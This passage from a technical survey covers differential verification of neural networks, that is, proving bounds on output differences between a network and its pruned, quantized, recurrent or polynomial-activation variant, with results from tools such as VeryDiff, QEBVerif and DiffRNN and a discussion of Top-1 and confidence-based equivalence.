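NeuroDiff is missing from the table because, like ReluDiff, it checks only one output. It also chooses which inputs to cut based on that output. Teuber and colleagues saw no clear way to extend this choice to all outputs, so they adapted VeryDiff to NeuroDiff's property. This is fairer than adapting NeuroDiff, because it lets NeuroDiff run as designed.

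| Questions | Total | VeryDiff, proofs | NeuroDiff, proofs | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, pruned | 338 | 169 | 121 | 43 |
| MNIST, pruned, three networks | 1,089 | 457 | 410 | 4.5 |

VeryDiff leads on both, but by much less on MNIST, where its 457 proofs are an increase of 11%. NeuroDiff's number of proofs on ACAS Xu is also close to α,β-CROWN's, although the two figures are for different properties. The gap in counterexamples is larger. VeryDiff found 161 on ACAS Xu and 242 on MNIST, compared with 79 and 48 for NeuroDiff. These results do not separate the effect of the zonotopes from that of faster code and a different rule for cutting.

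### Whether a general verifier is enough

Some researchers doubt that comparing networks needs special tools. In an abstract in the NASA Formal Methods Symposium's programme, *NFM 2024* (2024), Habeeb and Prabhakar propose to reduce the comparison to a question about the possible outputs of a single network, which existing verifiers can answer. They compare several verifiers on this task, along with other algorithms for checking ε-equivalence. They report that their approach has benefits and that some verifiers suit the task better than others.

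Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, show how such a merger works for a related property. If one network has fewer layers, they extend it with layers that pass positive values on unchanged. The construction therefore covers pairs of networks that the difference bounds described so far cannot handle, since those need matching layers. A final block computes the distance between the outputs, using the fact that |a − b| = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a). The two networks may receive different inputs, which is important for controllers because two controllers that give slightly different commands soon steer their systems into different states.

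For networks with matching layers, the evidence is mixed. Teuber and colleagues did not run Habeeb and Prabhakar's own program because, they reasoned, it relies on merged networks and α,β-CROWN, which they had already included. Their most useful evidence on the dispute comes from another comparison, in which they switched off VeryDiff's special rules and had it subtract the two zonotopes, which in effect made it a general zonotope verifier running on a merged network.

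| Questions | Total | α,β-CROWN on a merged network | VeryDiff, plain subtraction | VeryDiff, difference bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, pruned | 306 | 121 | 149 | 150 |
| MNIST, pruned | 701 | 175 | 23 | 352 |
| MNIST, pruned and retrained | 3,200 | not reported | 106 | 484 |

(The paper's table for this comparison also lists 1,761 counterexamples for the 701 questions in the second row, which is impossible, but its 352 proofs match the main results.)

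On ACAS Xu, the difference bounds add only one proof and slightly slow VeryDiff down on typical questions. They therefore account for almost none of its 29-proof lead over α,β-CROWN. Because ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, a tool that analyzes each box quickly can split the region until the boxes are small enough for plain subtraction to work. These figures support Habeeb and Prabhakar's argument, including their point that the choice of verifier matters.

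On MNIST, where hundreds of inputs vary, cutting up the input region helps little. Within the same time limit, VeryDiff proves 352 cases with difference bounds and 23 with plain subtraction. α,β-CROWN, run on the merged network, proves far more than plain subtraction but only half as many as VeryDiff with difference bounds. It falls furthest behind on the larger regions, where Teuber and colleagues report that the competing tools almost always ran out of time.

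The size of that gap is less certain than its direction. α,β-CROWN normally runs on a graphics processor, but here it had two minutes on one thread of an ordinary four-core processor. It might prove a good number more with better hardware or a different configuration. The paired ACAS Xu questions in the 2026 verification competition would not settle the matter either if they resemble these, since difference bounds helped least on ACAS Xu.

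A general verifier could combine the two approaches by recognising matching layers in a merged network and bounding their differences, while still using attacks and splitting on neurons. Teuber and colleagues suggest this as future work and name Marabou as a candidate because it already has a component that analyses the network layer by layer.

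## Quantized arithmetic, other layers and changed inputs

So far, f and f' have had different weights but the same ReLUs and the same input, and both have used exact arithmetic. In practice, the two computations often differ in other ways. For example, a small chip rounds every intermediate result, and a server that works on encrypted data can't compute a ReLU. Difference bounds still work in these cases, but the analysis needs a separate term for each new kind of difference, and some of these terms are harder to keep small than the term for a changed weight.

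### Rounding at every neuron

QEBVerif, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, compares f with a copy that stores each weight, input and hidden neuron output in a few bits. Every stored value is a whole number times a fixed step. With four bits, two of them after the binary point, the step is 0.25 and the largest unsigned value is 3.75.

A hidden neuron in f' still computes W'n' + b', but it then rounds the result to the nearest multiple of the step s. Rounding moves a number by at most s/2, so the difference before the activation function becomes

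**W'Δ + (W' − W)n + (b' − b) + r, with r between −s/2 and s/2.**

If the weights don't change and nothing is inherited, the first three terms are zero, but r remains. Each hidden neuron adds a new rounding error, and the next layer multiplies it by its weights. Suppose the step is 1/64, so each rounding error is at most 1/128, and a neuron in the next layer has 1,024 incoming weights with an average size of 0.03. The rounding errors can then shift its input by up to 1,024 · 0.03/128 = 0.24. Most of them would cancel on a real input, but a sound analysis has to allow for the case where they all add up.

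The two networks also receive slightly different inputs. QEBVerif's input regions consist of whole numbers k, such as grey levels from 0 to 255. The original network receives k/255, but f' receives k/256, because its number format only allows division by powers of two. The difference is therefore already slightly below zero at the input.

The four-bit example that showed why quantized weights alone are not enough is small enough to follow through:

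| Neuron | In f | In f', before rounding |
|---|---|---|
| A | ReLU(1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂) | 1.25x₁ − 0.25x₂ |
| B | ReLU(−0.7x₁ + 0.8x₂) | −0.75x₁ + 0.75x₂ |
| Output | 0.3A + 0.7B | 0.25A + 0.75B |

In a larger input region, the first input takes whole numbers from 6 to 12 and the second from 3 to 9. f divides them by 15 and f' by 16. The changed inputs and weights give a difference at A between −0.069 and 0.008. Rounding adds 0.125 in each direction, which widens the interval to [−0.194, 0.133] and accounts for about three-quarters of its width. At the output, QEBVerif's difference intervals give [−0.245, 0.118], while subtracting the two networks' ranges gives [−0.354, 0.330]. The region contains only 49 inputs, and trying them all gives a true range of about [−0.152, 0.002].

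### A ceiling that only one network has

A stored value also has an upper limit, t, and any larger result becomes t. This increases the number of case combinations from nine in ReluDiff to 18. A neuron in f is still on, off or unstable, but the value of its partner can stay below 0, stay between 0 and t, stay above t, cross 0, cross t, or cross both.

The new cases follow from the same kind of argument. Suppose the neuron in f is always on, and its partner is never negative but may exceed t. If n + Δ is at most t, the outputs differ by Δ. Otherwise f' outputs t, and the difference is t − n, which is then smaller than Δ. The result is always the smaller of the two:

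min(n + Δ, t) − n = min(Δ, t − n).

The ceiling can widen the gap between the two networks' values because only f' has it, whereas the ReLU can't because both networks apply it. For example, if n is in [3, 5], Δ is in [−0.1, 0.1] and the ceiling t is 3.75, the difference after the activation can be as low as −1.25. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, more bits make the rounding errors smaller, but the ceiling is just under 4 for every number of bits.

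### Results by number of bits

QEBVerif has two versions. The first carries plain intervals for the difference from layer to layer, as in the example. The second runs DeepPoly on f and an extension of DeepPoly, with rules for rounding and the ceiling, on f'. It then writes both networks' bounds as formulas in the shared inputs and subtracts one from the other. As the paper describes it, this subtraction replaces the layer-by-layer identity, so the second version gains more from the shared inputs and a better analysis of f' than from a carried difference.

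The MNIST questions use 30 images, and every pixel may change by up to three grey levels. Zhang and colleagues test each image at five tolerances, from 1 to 8, which makes 150 questions for each pair of networks. Like ReluDiff, QEBVerif checks only the score of the predicted class. The table shows how many proofs succeeded without further search.

| Hidden layers | Bits | Ranges subtracted | Difference intervals | Formulas |
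|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 neurons | 4 | 61 | 63 | 88 |
| | 6 | 66 | 115 | 130 |
| | 8 | 64 | 135 | 136 |
| 2 of 512 neurons | 4 | 2 | 2 | 35 |
| | 6 | 1 | 5 | 102 |
| | 8 | 1 | 50 | 128 |
| 4 of 1,024 neurons | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | 6 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| | 8 | 0 | 0 | 27 |

Carrying the difference helps by itself, most clearly with 8 bits, where it raises the number of proofs for the middle network from 1 to 50. It adds almost nothing with 4 bits, because the rounding errors are 16 times as large. On the largest network, only the formulas lead to any proofs, and most of these 27 proofs are for loose tolerances. A proof for one tolerance also holds for every larger one, so at most 5 of the 27 can be for a tolerance of 1.

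The largest classifier is almost as accurate with 4 bits (97.71%) as in full precision (97.97%), yet QEBVerif can prove only one of the 150 claims about the 4-bit version. Many of the unproved claims may still be true.

On ACAS Xu, subtracting the ranges can even prove more claims than the formulas do. For the smallest input regions, with 25 claims to prove at each number of bits, the formulas prove 0, 10, 24 and 25 at 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits, while subtraction proves 15, 5, 0 and 0. Zhang and colleagues attribute the formulas' failure at 4 bits to large rounding errors, which grow through the six hidden layers. The ceiling on the ranges of f' protects plain subtraction from the worst of this growth. The coarse grid probably helps plain subtraction too, because a narrow range can round to a single value.

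### Handing the rest to an optimizer

When the difference analysis can't prove a claim, QEBVerif encodes the question as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A 0-or-1 variable can represent whether a ReLU is on, and a whole-number variable can represent a rounded value. The program describes both networks exactly and adds the condition that their outputs differ by at least ε. Because absolute values are not linear, QEBVerif rewrites them using |g| = 2 · max(g, 0) − g and represents the maximum with one more 0-or-1 variable.

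An optimizer then searches for a solution, which would be a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, the claim is proved. This makes QEBVerif complete, unlike ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff.

QEBVerif can also add constraints to the program from its difference analysis, which has already computed an interval for the difference between each pair of hidden neurons. These constraints exclude no real input, but they can help the optimizer prune branches sooner.

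Zhang and colleagues tested the combination on 2,700 questions about one ACAS Xu network and the four smaller MNIST networks. Each question had a one-hour time limit, and the optimizer could use up to 24 threads.

| Method | Share of questions settled |
|---|---|
| Difference analysis alone | 60.2% |
| With the optimizer | 85.7% |
| With the optimizer and the difference constraints | 88.6% |

The first figure includes only proofs, since the difference analysis can't refute a claim. The extra constraints settle 79 more questions overall, though their effect varies from question to question. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the constraints sometimes interfere with the optimizer's own heuristics. They left the largest MNIST network out of this test to save time.

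### Networks with memory

*DiffRNN* (Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues, 2020) extended ReluDiff's method to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and keep a set of numbers, the hidden state, as memory. At each step, the network multiplies the old state by one weight matrix, W, and the new input by another, V, then adds the results and applies an activation function to get the new state.

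One can unroll a recurrent network into a feed-forward one, with a layer for each time step. If h is the old state in f, and Δ is the difference between the old states, the difference before the activation function is

W'Δ + (W' − W)h + (V' − V)x.

Every layer of the unrolled network has the same weights, so the same weight changes add to the difference at each step. If each step multiplies the difference from the previous step by 1.5 and adds 0.01, the difference reaches 0.13 after five steps and 1.13 after ten.

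Recurrent networks usually use the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, or tanh, a similar curve that rises from −1 to 1. ReluDiff's nine cases don't apply to these curves, because they have no straight pieces. DiffRNN instead looks for the largest and smallest values of

σ(n + Δ) − σ(n),

where σ is the activation function. Since σ always rises, the expression is largest when Δ is as large as possible and smallest when Δ is as small as possible. This leaves only n to choose. For a fixed positive Δ, the expression peaks at n = −Δ/2, where the two points lie on either side of the steepest part of the curve, and it falls off in both directions. The largest value is therefore at the peak if the range of n includes it, and otherwise at the end of the range nearest to it. The smallest value is always at one of the ends. For negative Δ, the picture is upside down. Working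 through the possibilities gives 12 cases, so the tool only has to insert numbers.

For n in [2, 4] and Δ in [0.1, 0.2], the sigmoid outputs differ by between 0.002 and 0.019. Subtracting one output range from the other gives [−0.091, 0.104], an interval about 11 times as wide. Both curves are nearly flat far from zero, so a neuron there passes on very little of the difference it receives. NeuroDiff's planes also hold for these functions but don't account for this flattening.

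LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) are harder to handle because they multiply stored values by gates, which are sigmoid outputs between 0 and 1. The difference therefore involves products such as σ(x) · tanh(y) from both networks. Mohammadinejad and colleagues found no practical way to list the cases in advance, so DiffRNN searches for the extreme values numerically. Because this search can miss the true extremes, DiffRNN checks the resulting bounds with dReal, a solver that can prove inequalities about nonlinear functions, and widens them slightly until dReal confirms them.

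In the self-equality test, POPQORN, a verifier for single recurrent networks, could not prove that the two copies' outputs differ by less than ε for any ε below 2, while DiffRNN proved it for every positive ε.

In the main experiments, f' had weights truncated to 16 bits. Either every input could change by up to 1% of its range in either direction, or three inputs could take any value. For comparison, the researchers used CROWN, an earlier version of α,β-CROWN, on the feed-forward networks and POPQORN on the others. The totals in the table are sums of the rows in the paper's tables, and they differ slightly from the totals in its text.

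| Networks | ε | Questions | DiffRNN, proofs | CROWN or POPQORN, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, sigmoid, MNIST | 1 | 600 | 600 | 224 |
| Feed-forward, tanh, HAR | 2 | 600 | 591 | 282 |
| Recurrent, tanh, MNIST | 1 | 600 | 502 | 141 |
| Recurrent, tanh, HAR | 2 | 600 | 598 | 478 |
| LSTM, HAR | 0.1 | 600 | 600 | 0 |

Longer sequences are harder to verify, as the growth of the difference suggests. When every input varied, DiffRNN proved all 100 claims about an MNIST network that reads each image in 4 steps, but only 57 for a network that takes 7 steps and 50 for one that takes 14. These networks also have different numbers of neurons, so sequence length may not be the only cause.

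DiffRNN's perfect score on LSTMs didn't carry over to MNIST, where it proved nothing on three LSTMs. Its difference intervals began to loosen after two time steps, which left dReal much larger regions to search. Mohammadinejad and colleagues say the method is limited to networks with a single recurrent layer and up to 20 time steps.

### Polynomials in place of ReLUs

Homomorphic encryption lets a server run a network on a client's private data without being able to read it. The server computes directly on the encrypted data and returns an encrypted result. CKKS, a widely used scheme, supports addition and multiplication but not the maximum operation in ReLU, so each ReLU must be replaced with a polynomial that approximates it. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, by Kern, Manino and colleagues, extends VeryDiff to compare a network f with its polynomial approximation f'.

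The two networks have exactly the same weights and biases, so the linear layers create no new difference. All of it comes from the activation functions. If π is the polynomial that replaces a ReLU, one can split the difference between two paired neurons into two parts:

π(n') − ReLU(n) = [π(n') − ReLU(n')] + [ReLU(n') − ReLU(n)].

The first bracket is the polynomial's error at a single point. If the polynomial is never off by more than 0.01, it adds at most 0.01 in either direction. The second bracket is the difference between two ReLUs, which VeryDiff can already bound.

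But a polynomial stays close to a ReLU only within the interval for which it was designed. Outside that interval it soon diverges towards plus or minus infinity, and a single neuron that leaves its interval can ruin the whole output. Designers usually estimate the intervals by running the network on sample data, which doesn't guarantee that other inputs will keep the neurons within them. Kern and colleagues tested an MNIST classifier built this way on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, and 5.18% of the images pushed some neuron out of its interval. For a network that classifies small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, they could push a neuron out of its interval with 46.7% of the test images by slightly rotating them and adding noise.

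Their method works through the network one layer at a time. An ordinary verifier first bounds the values that each neuron in f' can receive, treating the earlier polynomials as the original activation functions plus a small unknown error. A standard fitting procedure then finds a polynomial for that interval and a limit on its error. In the resulting networks, the values each neuron receives stay within its interval for every input in the region. Using polynomials lowered the larger CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 77.3% to 75.1% and barely changed the accuracy of the others.

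Kern and colleagues use a general verifier for the intervals, because it bounds single neurons more tightly, and VeryDiff's zonotopes for the difference between the outputs. An earlier tool, ZonoPoly, used zonotopes for both.

They also found ways to make the difference itself smaller. Giving each neuron its own polynomial, instead of one per layer, reduced the error by a factor of at least 4.7 in their experiments. Smooth activation functions also help. GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, has no kink at zero, so its polynomial approximations improve much faster than ReLU's as their degree increases. The proved bound covers only the error from the polynomials. Encryption adds a small random error that must be estimated separately.

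### One network, two inputs

Difference bounds can also compare two runs of a single network on different inputs. Because both runs use the same weights, the identity reduces to WΔ, and any difference in the outputs comes only from the inputs.

DiffPoly, introduced by Banerjee, Xu and Singh in 2024, tracks linear bounds on the difference between such runs. Athavale and colleagues describe the underlying question as whether one perturbation, added to every input in a fixed set, can make the network misclassify them all. Subtracting one perturbed input from another cancels the shared perturbation, so the initial difference between their runs is a known constant. Banerjee and Singh present a related tool, RACoon, in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024). They criticize one earlier verifier for ignoring the links between runs and another for recording them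 only at the input layer.

TwoSafe, which Athavale and colleagues built on VeryDiff, is meant to prove a broader property. The network must assign the same class to any two inputs in a large region, neither fixed in advance, if the inputs are close together and the network is confident enough in its answers.

Starting from a difference of zero, as VeryDiff does, would be unsound here because the proof would cover only pairs of identical inputs. Widening the initial difference isn't enough either. Let x and y be numbers between 0 and 1 that differ by at most 0.1. If the formulas for both are 0.5 + 0.5e, they still describe the same number, whatever range the tool gives the difference. If x and y have separate variables instead, their formulas allow a difference of up to 1, ten times the actual limit.

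TwoSafe gives the two inputs one shared variable, e, and splits the perturbation between two private ones, a and b:

- x = 0.5 + 0.45e + 0.05a
- y = 0.5 + 0.45e + 0.05b
- y − x = 0.05b − 0.05a

Each input can still reach both 0 and 1, and the difference never exceeds 0.1. Athavale and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that this construction covers every allowed pair of inputs and no others.

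TwoSafe splits the region by halving the range of a variable. Halving e, for example, restricts both inputs to [0, 0.55] in one half and [0.45, 1] in the other, and these ranges overlap just enough to keep every close pair together. Cutting the region itself at 0.5 and analyzing each half separately would miss pairs such as 0.48 and 0.52.

The earlier tool for this property, which ran Marabou on two merged copies of the network, handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe proved the property for networks with up to 500. The largest is a HAR classifier with 561 inputs and a single hidden layer. For perturbations of 0.001, each proof on it took seconds and needed no cuts. It was trained with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier. The ACAS Xu network has only 300 ReLUs but six hidden layers, and its hardest proof took almost two hours and needed 168,798 cuts.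 The ACAS Xu proofs may also be vacuous, because the researchers found no input on which the network reaches the required confidence.

### How large the networks are

The largest networks in these experiments are still small by current standards.

| Comparison | Largest network with proofs |
|---|---|
| Truncated weights, ReLU or sigmoid | 4 hidden layers of 1,024 neurons |
| Quantized weights and activations | 4 hidden layers of 1,024 neurons |
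| Recurrent, truncated weights | 1 layer of 128 neurons, 4 time steps |
| LSTM, truncated weights | 1 layer of 64 cells, 3 time steps |
| Polynomial activations | Convolutional, about 3,100 hidden neurons |
| Same network, two inputs | 1 hidden layer of 500 neurons |

The largest network in the table has four layers of 1,024 neurons and about 4 million weights. The share of claims proved about it varies widely. DiffRNN proved all 200 claims about a sigmoid version with truncated weights, while QEBVerif proved 27 of 150 about an 8-bit ReLU version.

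A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights across an image. Each convolution is a weight matrix with many repeated entries and zeros, so the identity for linear layers holds unchanged. The size in the table comes from the CIFAR-10 network that Kern and colleagues used to test for overflows. That test shows that their construction works at that scale, but not how tight the bound on the output difference is.

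None of these works proves such a bound for a language model or any other transformer. One obstacle is size, since language models commonly have billions of weights. Another is the attention mechanism, which multiplies computed values by each other, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies them by fixed weights. The difference between two products can still be split exactly, as p'q' − pq = p'(q' − q) + (p' − p)q, but p' is now an uncertain value instead of a known weight. The same problem arises in the gates of LSTMs, where DiffRNN's bounds began to loosen after two time steps.

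## Which claims about classifiers difference bounds help to prove

Most of the proofs so far limit how far a score can move between f and f'. But the user of a classifier usually sees only the class with the highest score, which depends on the order of the scores and not on their size. A tiny change can alter that order, and a large one can leave it intact:

| Scores in f | Scores in f' | Largest change | Class in f | Class in f' |
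|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1.00, B: 0.99 | A: 0.98, B: 0.99 | 0.02 | A | B |
| A: 3, B: 1 | A: 8, B: 6 | 5 | A | A |

Whether the predicted class changes depends on the lead of one class over the other. The pair of networks in the top row satisfies ε-equivalence for ε = 0.05, but the class flips because A's lead over B falls from 0.01 to −0.01. In the bottom row, both scores rise by the same amount, so A's lead stays at 2 and the class stays the same, although the pair violates ε-equivalence even for ε = 4.

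### Top-1 equivalence

Top-1 equivalence requires f and f' to rank the same class first on every input in the region. If two classes tie for first place in f, they must tie in f' as well. Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as deciding ε-equivalence.

The claim is usually false on a large region. Such a region typically contains a decision boundary of f, where two classes tie for the highest score, and the claim can hold only if f' has its boundary in exactly the same place. Pruning nearly always moves the boundary a little, which changes the class of the inputs between the old boundary and the new one. A small region around a test image often contains no boundary, so the claim is more likely to hold there.

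### The argument against difference bounds

One would expect tight bounds on the difference between two networks to help prove that they choose the same class. Teuber and colleagues argue that they don't. Let g be the lead of class k over class j in f, g' the same lead in f', and D = g' − g the change in the lead. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The class flips from k to j only if g ≥ 0 and g' < 0.
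2. If the analysis shows that D is never below p, then g' ≥ g + p.
3. Top-1 equivalence covers every input on which f ranks k first, including those where k is barely ahead. The claim therefore guarantees only that g ≥ 0, which gives g' ≥ p.
4. For two different networks p is probably negative, since a change in the weights tends to favour k on some inputs and j on others.
5. A negative p does not rule out a flip, however close to zero it is.

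Better difference bounds move p closer to zero, but a proof requires p to reach zero. Teuber and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of differential verification, whatever kind of bounds a tool uses.

Their measurements agree. On MNIST networks, they again compared VeryDiff's difference bounds with plain subtraction.

| Questions about Top-1 equivalence | Total | Proofs, difference bounds | Proofs, plain subtraction | Counterexamples, difference bounds | Counterexamples, plain subtraction |
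|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pruned, two networks | 1,199 | 885 | 895 | 53 | 74 |
| MNIST, pruned and retrained | 2,400 | 1,401 | 1,433 | 131 | 152 |

On the questions that both versions settled, the difference bounds typically made VeryDiff about 25% slower. Teuber and colleagues attribute this to the time needed to compute the third zonotope. Without that computation, the tool can cut the region into more pieces in the same time.

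Plain subtraction gives a proof for 60% of the Top-1 questions about the retrained networks, but only 3% of the ε-equivalence questions. Near a test image, the correct class is often so far ahead that even loose bounds on each network separately are enough to answer the Top-1 question. The ε-equivalence questions also include some larger regions, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

### How far the argument reaches

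Step 3 assumes that all we know about the lead in f is that g ≥ 0, but often we know more. If an analysis of f shows that k leads by at least 3 everywhere in the region, and no score changes by more than 1, then k leads by at least 1 in f' and the class can't flip.

*Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018) uses the same reasoning for a linear classifier, which predicts a class from the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. On every training example, the sum lies at least γ away from zero on the correct side. A random procedure sets most of the weights to zero and enlarges the others to compensate, so the number of nonzero weights left is proportional to 1/γ². On any one input, the sum probably moves by no more than γ, so the compressed classifier makes the same prediction. This argument gives a probability for each input, whereas difference bounds could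 give a guarantee for a whole region.

VeryDiff rarely benefits from this, because a tool that can prove a lead of 3 in f can usually prove a similar lead in a close copy directly. Difference bounds would be more useful if a slower, more exact verifier had already proved the lead in f, since they could then extend that result to each new copy without repeating the slow proof. Teuber and colleagues didn't test this case.

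The argument also uses only the lowest value of D, while VeryDiff keeps D as a formula. Suppose f' is f with all the weights and biases of the last layer doubled. Every score doubles, so the class never changes. The change in the lead is D = g, which is negative wherever j is ahead, so p is negative too. But g' = g + D = 2g, which can't be negative unless g is. VeryDiff's formulas preserve this link between D and g, so they prove Top-1 equivalence even across the decision boundary, where separate bounds fail. This example is simple enough to check without a verifier, but it shows that difference bounds can still be useful when p is negative.

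The difference bounds made VeryDiff 17.4 times faster on one question about the pruned networks. In their appendix, Teuber and colleagues write only that differential reasoning "rarely helps" with Top-1 equivalence, and this weaker conclusion fits the evidence better.

### Counting only confident inputs

Their remedy is to leave out the inputs on which f barely prefers one class to another. Many classifiers turn their scores z₁, …, zₙ into numbers that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

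softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

The network's confidence is the largest of these numbers. In the examples at the start of this section, the confidence of f is 50.2% for the scores 1.00 and 0.99, and 88% for the scores 3 and 1.

Teuber and colleagues call f' δ-Top-1 equivalent to f on a region if f' ranks the same class first as f on every input for which the confidence of f is at least δ. The definition does not restrict the confidence of f'. The threshold δ is at least 0.5 and less than 1. With δ = 0.8, the flip in the top row of the table no longer counts as a violation.

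This definition helps because high confidence implies a lead in the scores. Suppose class i has a confidence of at least δ:

exp(zᵢ) ≥ δ · (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

Moving the term for class i to the left gives

(1 − δ) · exp(zᵢ) ≥ δ · (the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all other classes j).

Every term in that sum is positive, so the inequality still holds if one keeps only a single rival j. Dividing and taking logarithms then gives

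**zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)).**

| Confidence δ | Smallest lead over any rival |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 |
| 1 − 10⁻⁷ | 16.1 |

For δ = 0.9, step 3 starts from g ≥ 2.2 instead of g ≥ 0, so g' ≥ 2.2 + p, and the class can't flip as long as p is above −2.2. The lead changes by at most the sum of the changes in the two scores, so the class also can't flip if each score changes by less than 1.09, half of the unrounded lead.

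A proof of ε-equivalence with ε = 1 for all outputs also proves 0.9-Top-1 equivalence on the same region. VeryDiff's 352 proofs for the pruned MNIST network used this tolerance, so each also guarantees that both networks predict the same digit wherever the original is at least 90% confident.

Difference bounds can help whenever a violation requires a change of some minimum size. For ordinary Top-1 equivalence, that minimum is zero. Teuber and colleagues say the new claim suits difference bounds because it places a stricter condition on f than on f', but a violation can also require a minimum change when the two conditions are the same. In one version of the robustness property that TwoSafe checks, Athavale and colleagues require high confidence in both runs of the network. A violation at 90% confidence then means that a lead of at least 2.2 for one class turns into a lead of at least 2.2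 for another, a change of at least 4.4.

With more than two classes, a lead of 2.2 over each rival doesn't guarantee 90% confidence. If there are five classes and the winner leads each of the other four by exactly 2.2, its confidence is 9/(9 + 4), or 69%. A test based on the lead therefore also covers some inputs that the claim leaves out, which can cause false alarms. At δ = 0.99, the corresponding lead gives 96% confidence with five classes, so the gap between the threshold and the actual confidence shrinks as the threshold rises.

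### The linear program

VeryDiff checks both kinds of Top-1 claim with linear programs, whose unknowns are the shared variables of the three zonotopes. For a class k that f might rank first and a rival j, the program looks for the largest possible lead of j over k in f', subject to two conditions:

- In f, class k leads every other class by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), or by at least 0 for ordinary Top-1 equivalence.
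- The scores in f' equal the scores in f plus the difference Δ.

If the largest possible lead is zero or less, then f' never ranks j above k on an input that f confidently assigns to k. Showing this for every pair proves the claim. That takes up to 20 programs for five classes and 90 for ten, but all the programs for one k have the same constraints, so the solver can start each one from the previous solution. If the largest possible lead is positive, VeryDiff tests the corresponding input and, unless f' really does change the class there, splits the region as usual.

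A small example shows what the difference bounds add. Suppose the lead of k over j is 1 + 2e + 1.5a in f and 1 + 2e + 1.5b in f'. Here e comes from the shared input, while a and b are the separate errors from unstable neurons. The difference bounds show that the lead changes by at most 0.3. The lowest possible lead of k in f' is then:

| Condition on the lead in f | Separate bounds | Difference bounds |
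|---|---|---|
| At least 0 (Top-1) | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| At least 2.2 (δ = 0.9) | −0.8 | 1.9 |

For ordinary Top-1 equivalence, the difference bounds greatly improve the result, but it stays below zero, so it does not prove equivalence. With the confidence threshold, adding the difference bounds makes a previously failing proof succeed.

### Results on jet classifiers

Teuber and colleagues tested the new claim on the LHC jet classifiers. They trained four networks, three with two hidden layers of 20, 40 or 80 neurons and one with four layers of 20. They made 40 modified networks by removing 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50% of the neurons from each, then retraining for either a tenth of a pass or a full pass through the training data. They tested each modified network with five sizes of input region, from 0.1 to 3 standard deviations, and eight thresholds, from δ = 0.5 to δ = 1 − 10⁻⁷. This gave 1,600 questions,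 each with a time limit of ten minutes.

Most of the claims were false; Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples to 1,427 of them. The original networks classify about 75% of jets correctly, while 17 of the 40 modified copies fell below 60%. But those 17 account for only 680 of the claims, so at least 747 of the false claims concern the other 23 copies, all of which kept an accuracy above 73%. Networks with similar accuracy could therefore still disagree, even on inputs where the original was confident. The regions are large, however, so some of these inputs may combine measurements that no real jet would produce.

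That leaves 173 questions without a known counterexample. VeryDiff proved the claim for 77 of them and α,β-CROWN for 18. Both tools succeeded on at most 18 questions, and VeryDiff's median speedup on those was 324.5×. However, α,β-CROWN again ran on a single processor thread, and it needed an extra layer with 25 outputs to express the claim because it doesn't directly support conditions that compare outputs in this way.

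The comparison with plain subtraction shows that most of VeryDiff's lead in proofs has little to do with difference bounds. Teuber and colleagues ran the same comparison on small networks that distinguish two varieties of rice using seven measurements.

| Questions | Total | Proved by both versions | Only with difference bounds | Only with plain subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC, pruned and retrained | 1,600 | 70 | 7 | 3 |
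| Rice, pruned | 640 | 199 | 37 | 1 |
| Rice, pruned and retrained | 1,152 | 339 | 8 | none reported |

Plain subtraction proves 73 of the LHC claims, four times as many as α,β-CROWN. Difference bounds raise the total only to 77, but they help with the more useful claims. The seven claims proved only with difference bounds have thresholds δ between 0.9 and 0.9999, while the three proved only with plain subtraction all have δ = 1 − 10⁻⁷. For one network with two layers of 20 neurons, pruned by 10%, the difference bounds proved 0.9-Top-1 equivalence in 300 seconds. Plain subtraction made four times as many cuts but had covered only 19% of the region when it ran out of time after ten minutes.

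Among the LHC claims that both versions proved, the version with difference bounds was up to 677 times faster at δ = 0.99, and its advantage shrank as δ approached 1. A threshold near 1 leaves few inputs to check and requires such a large lead in f that loose bounds often suffice. At δ = 0.5 the required lead is zero, and the test is the same as for ordinary Top-1 equivalence. Teuber and colleagues therefore suspect that difference bounds help most at some threshold between 0.5 and 0.9.

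Some of the proofs guarantee very little. α,β-CROWN proved a claim for only 10 of the 40 modified networks. For seven of these, VeryDiff could prove a claim with a lower threshold, which covers more inputs. For the other three, neither tool proved a claim with a threshold below δ = 1 − 10⁻⁷, so the proofs apply only where the original network's confidence is at least 99.99999%. The original network is right about three-quarters of the time, so if its confidence matched its accuracy, few jets would reach that threshold.

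### Confident mistakes

Teuber and colleagues justify basing the guarantee on confidence by treating the original network, including its confidence, as the trusted reference. The guarantee is that f' repeats the decisions of f, whether or not those decisions are correct. If f confidently mistakes a gluon jet for a quark jet, f' has to make the same mistake. The developers of f have to determine separately whether it is good enough to serve as a reference before they compress it.

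The number of inputs the guarantee covers still depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing all the scores of f by ten changes none of its decisions, but it reduces a lead of 5 to 0.5. With two classes, that lowers the confidence from 99.3% to 62%, so the guarantee at δ = 0.9 no longer covers that input. If f never reaches the threshold anywhere in the region, the claim is true but covers no inputs. A proof is therefore more informative if it comes with the share of real data on which f reaches the threshold.

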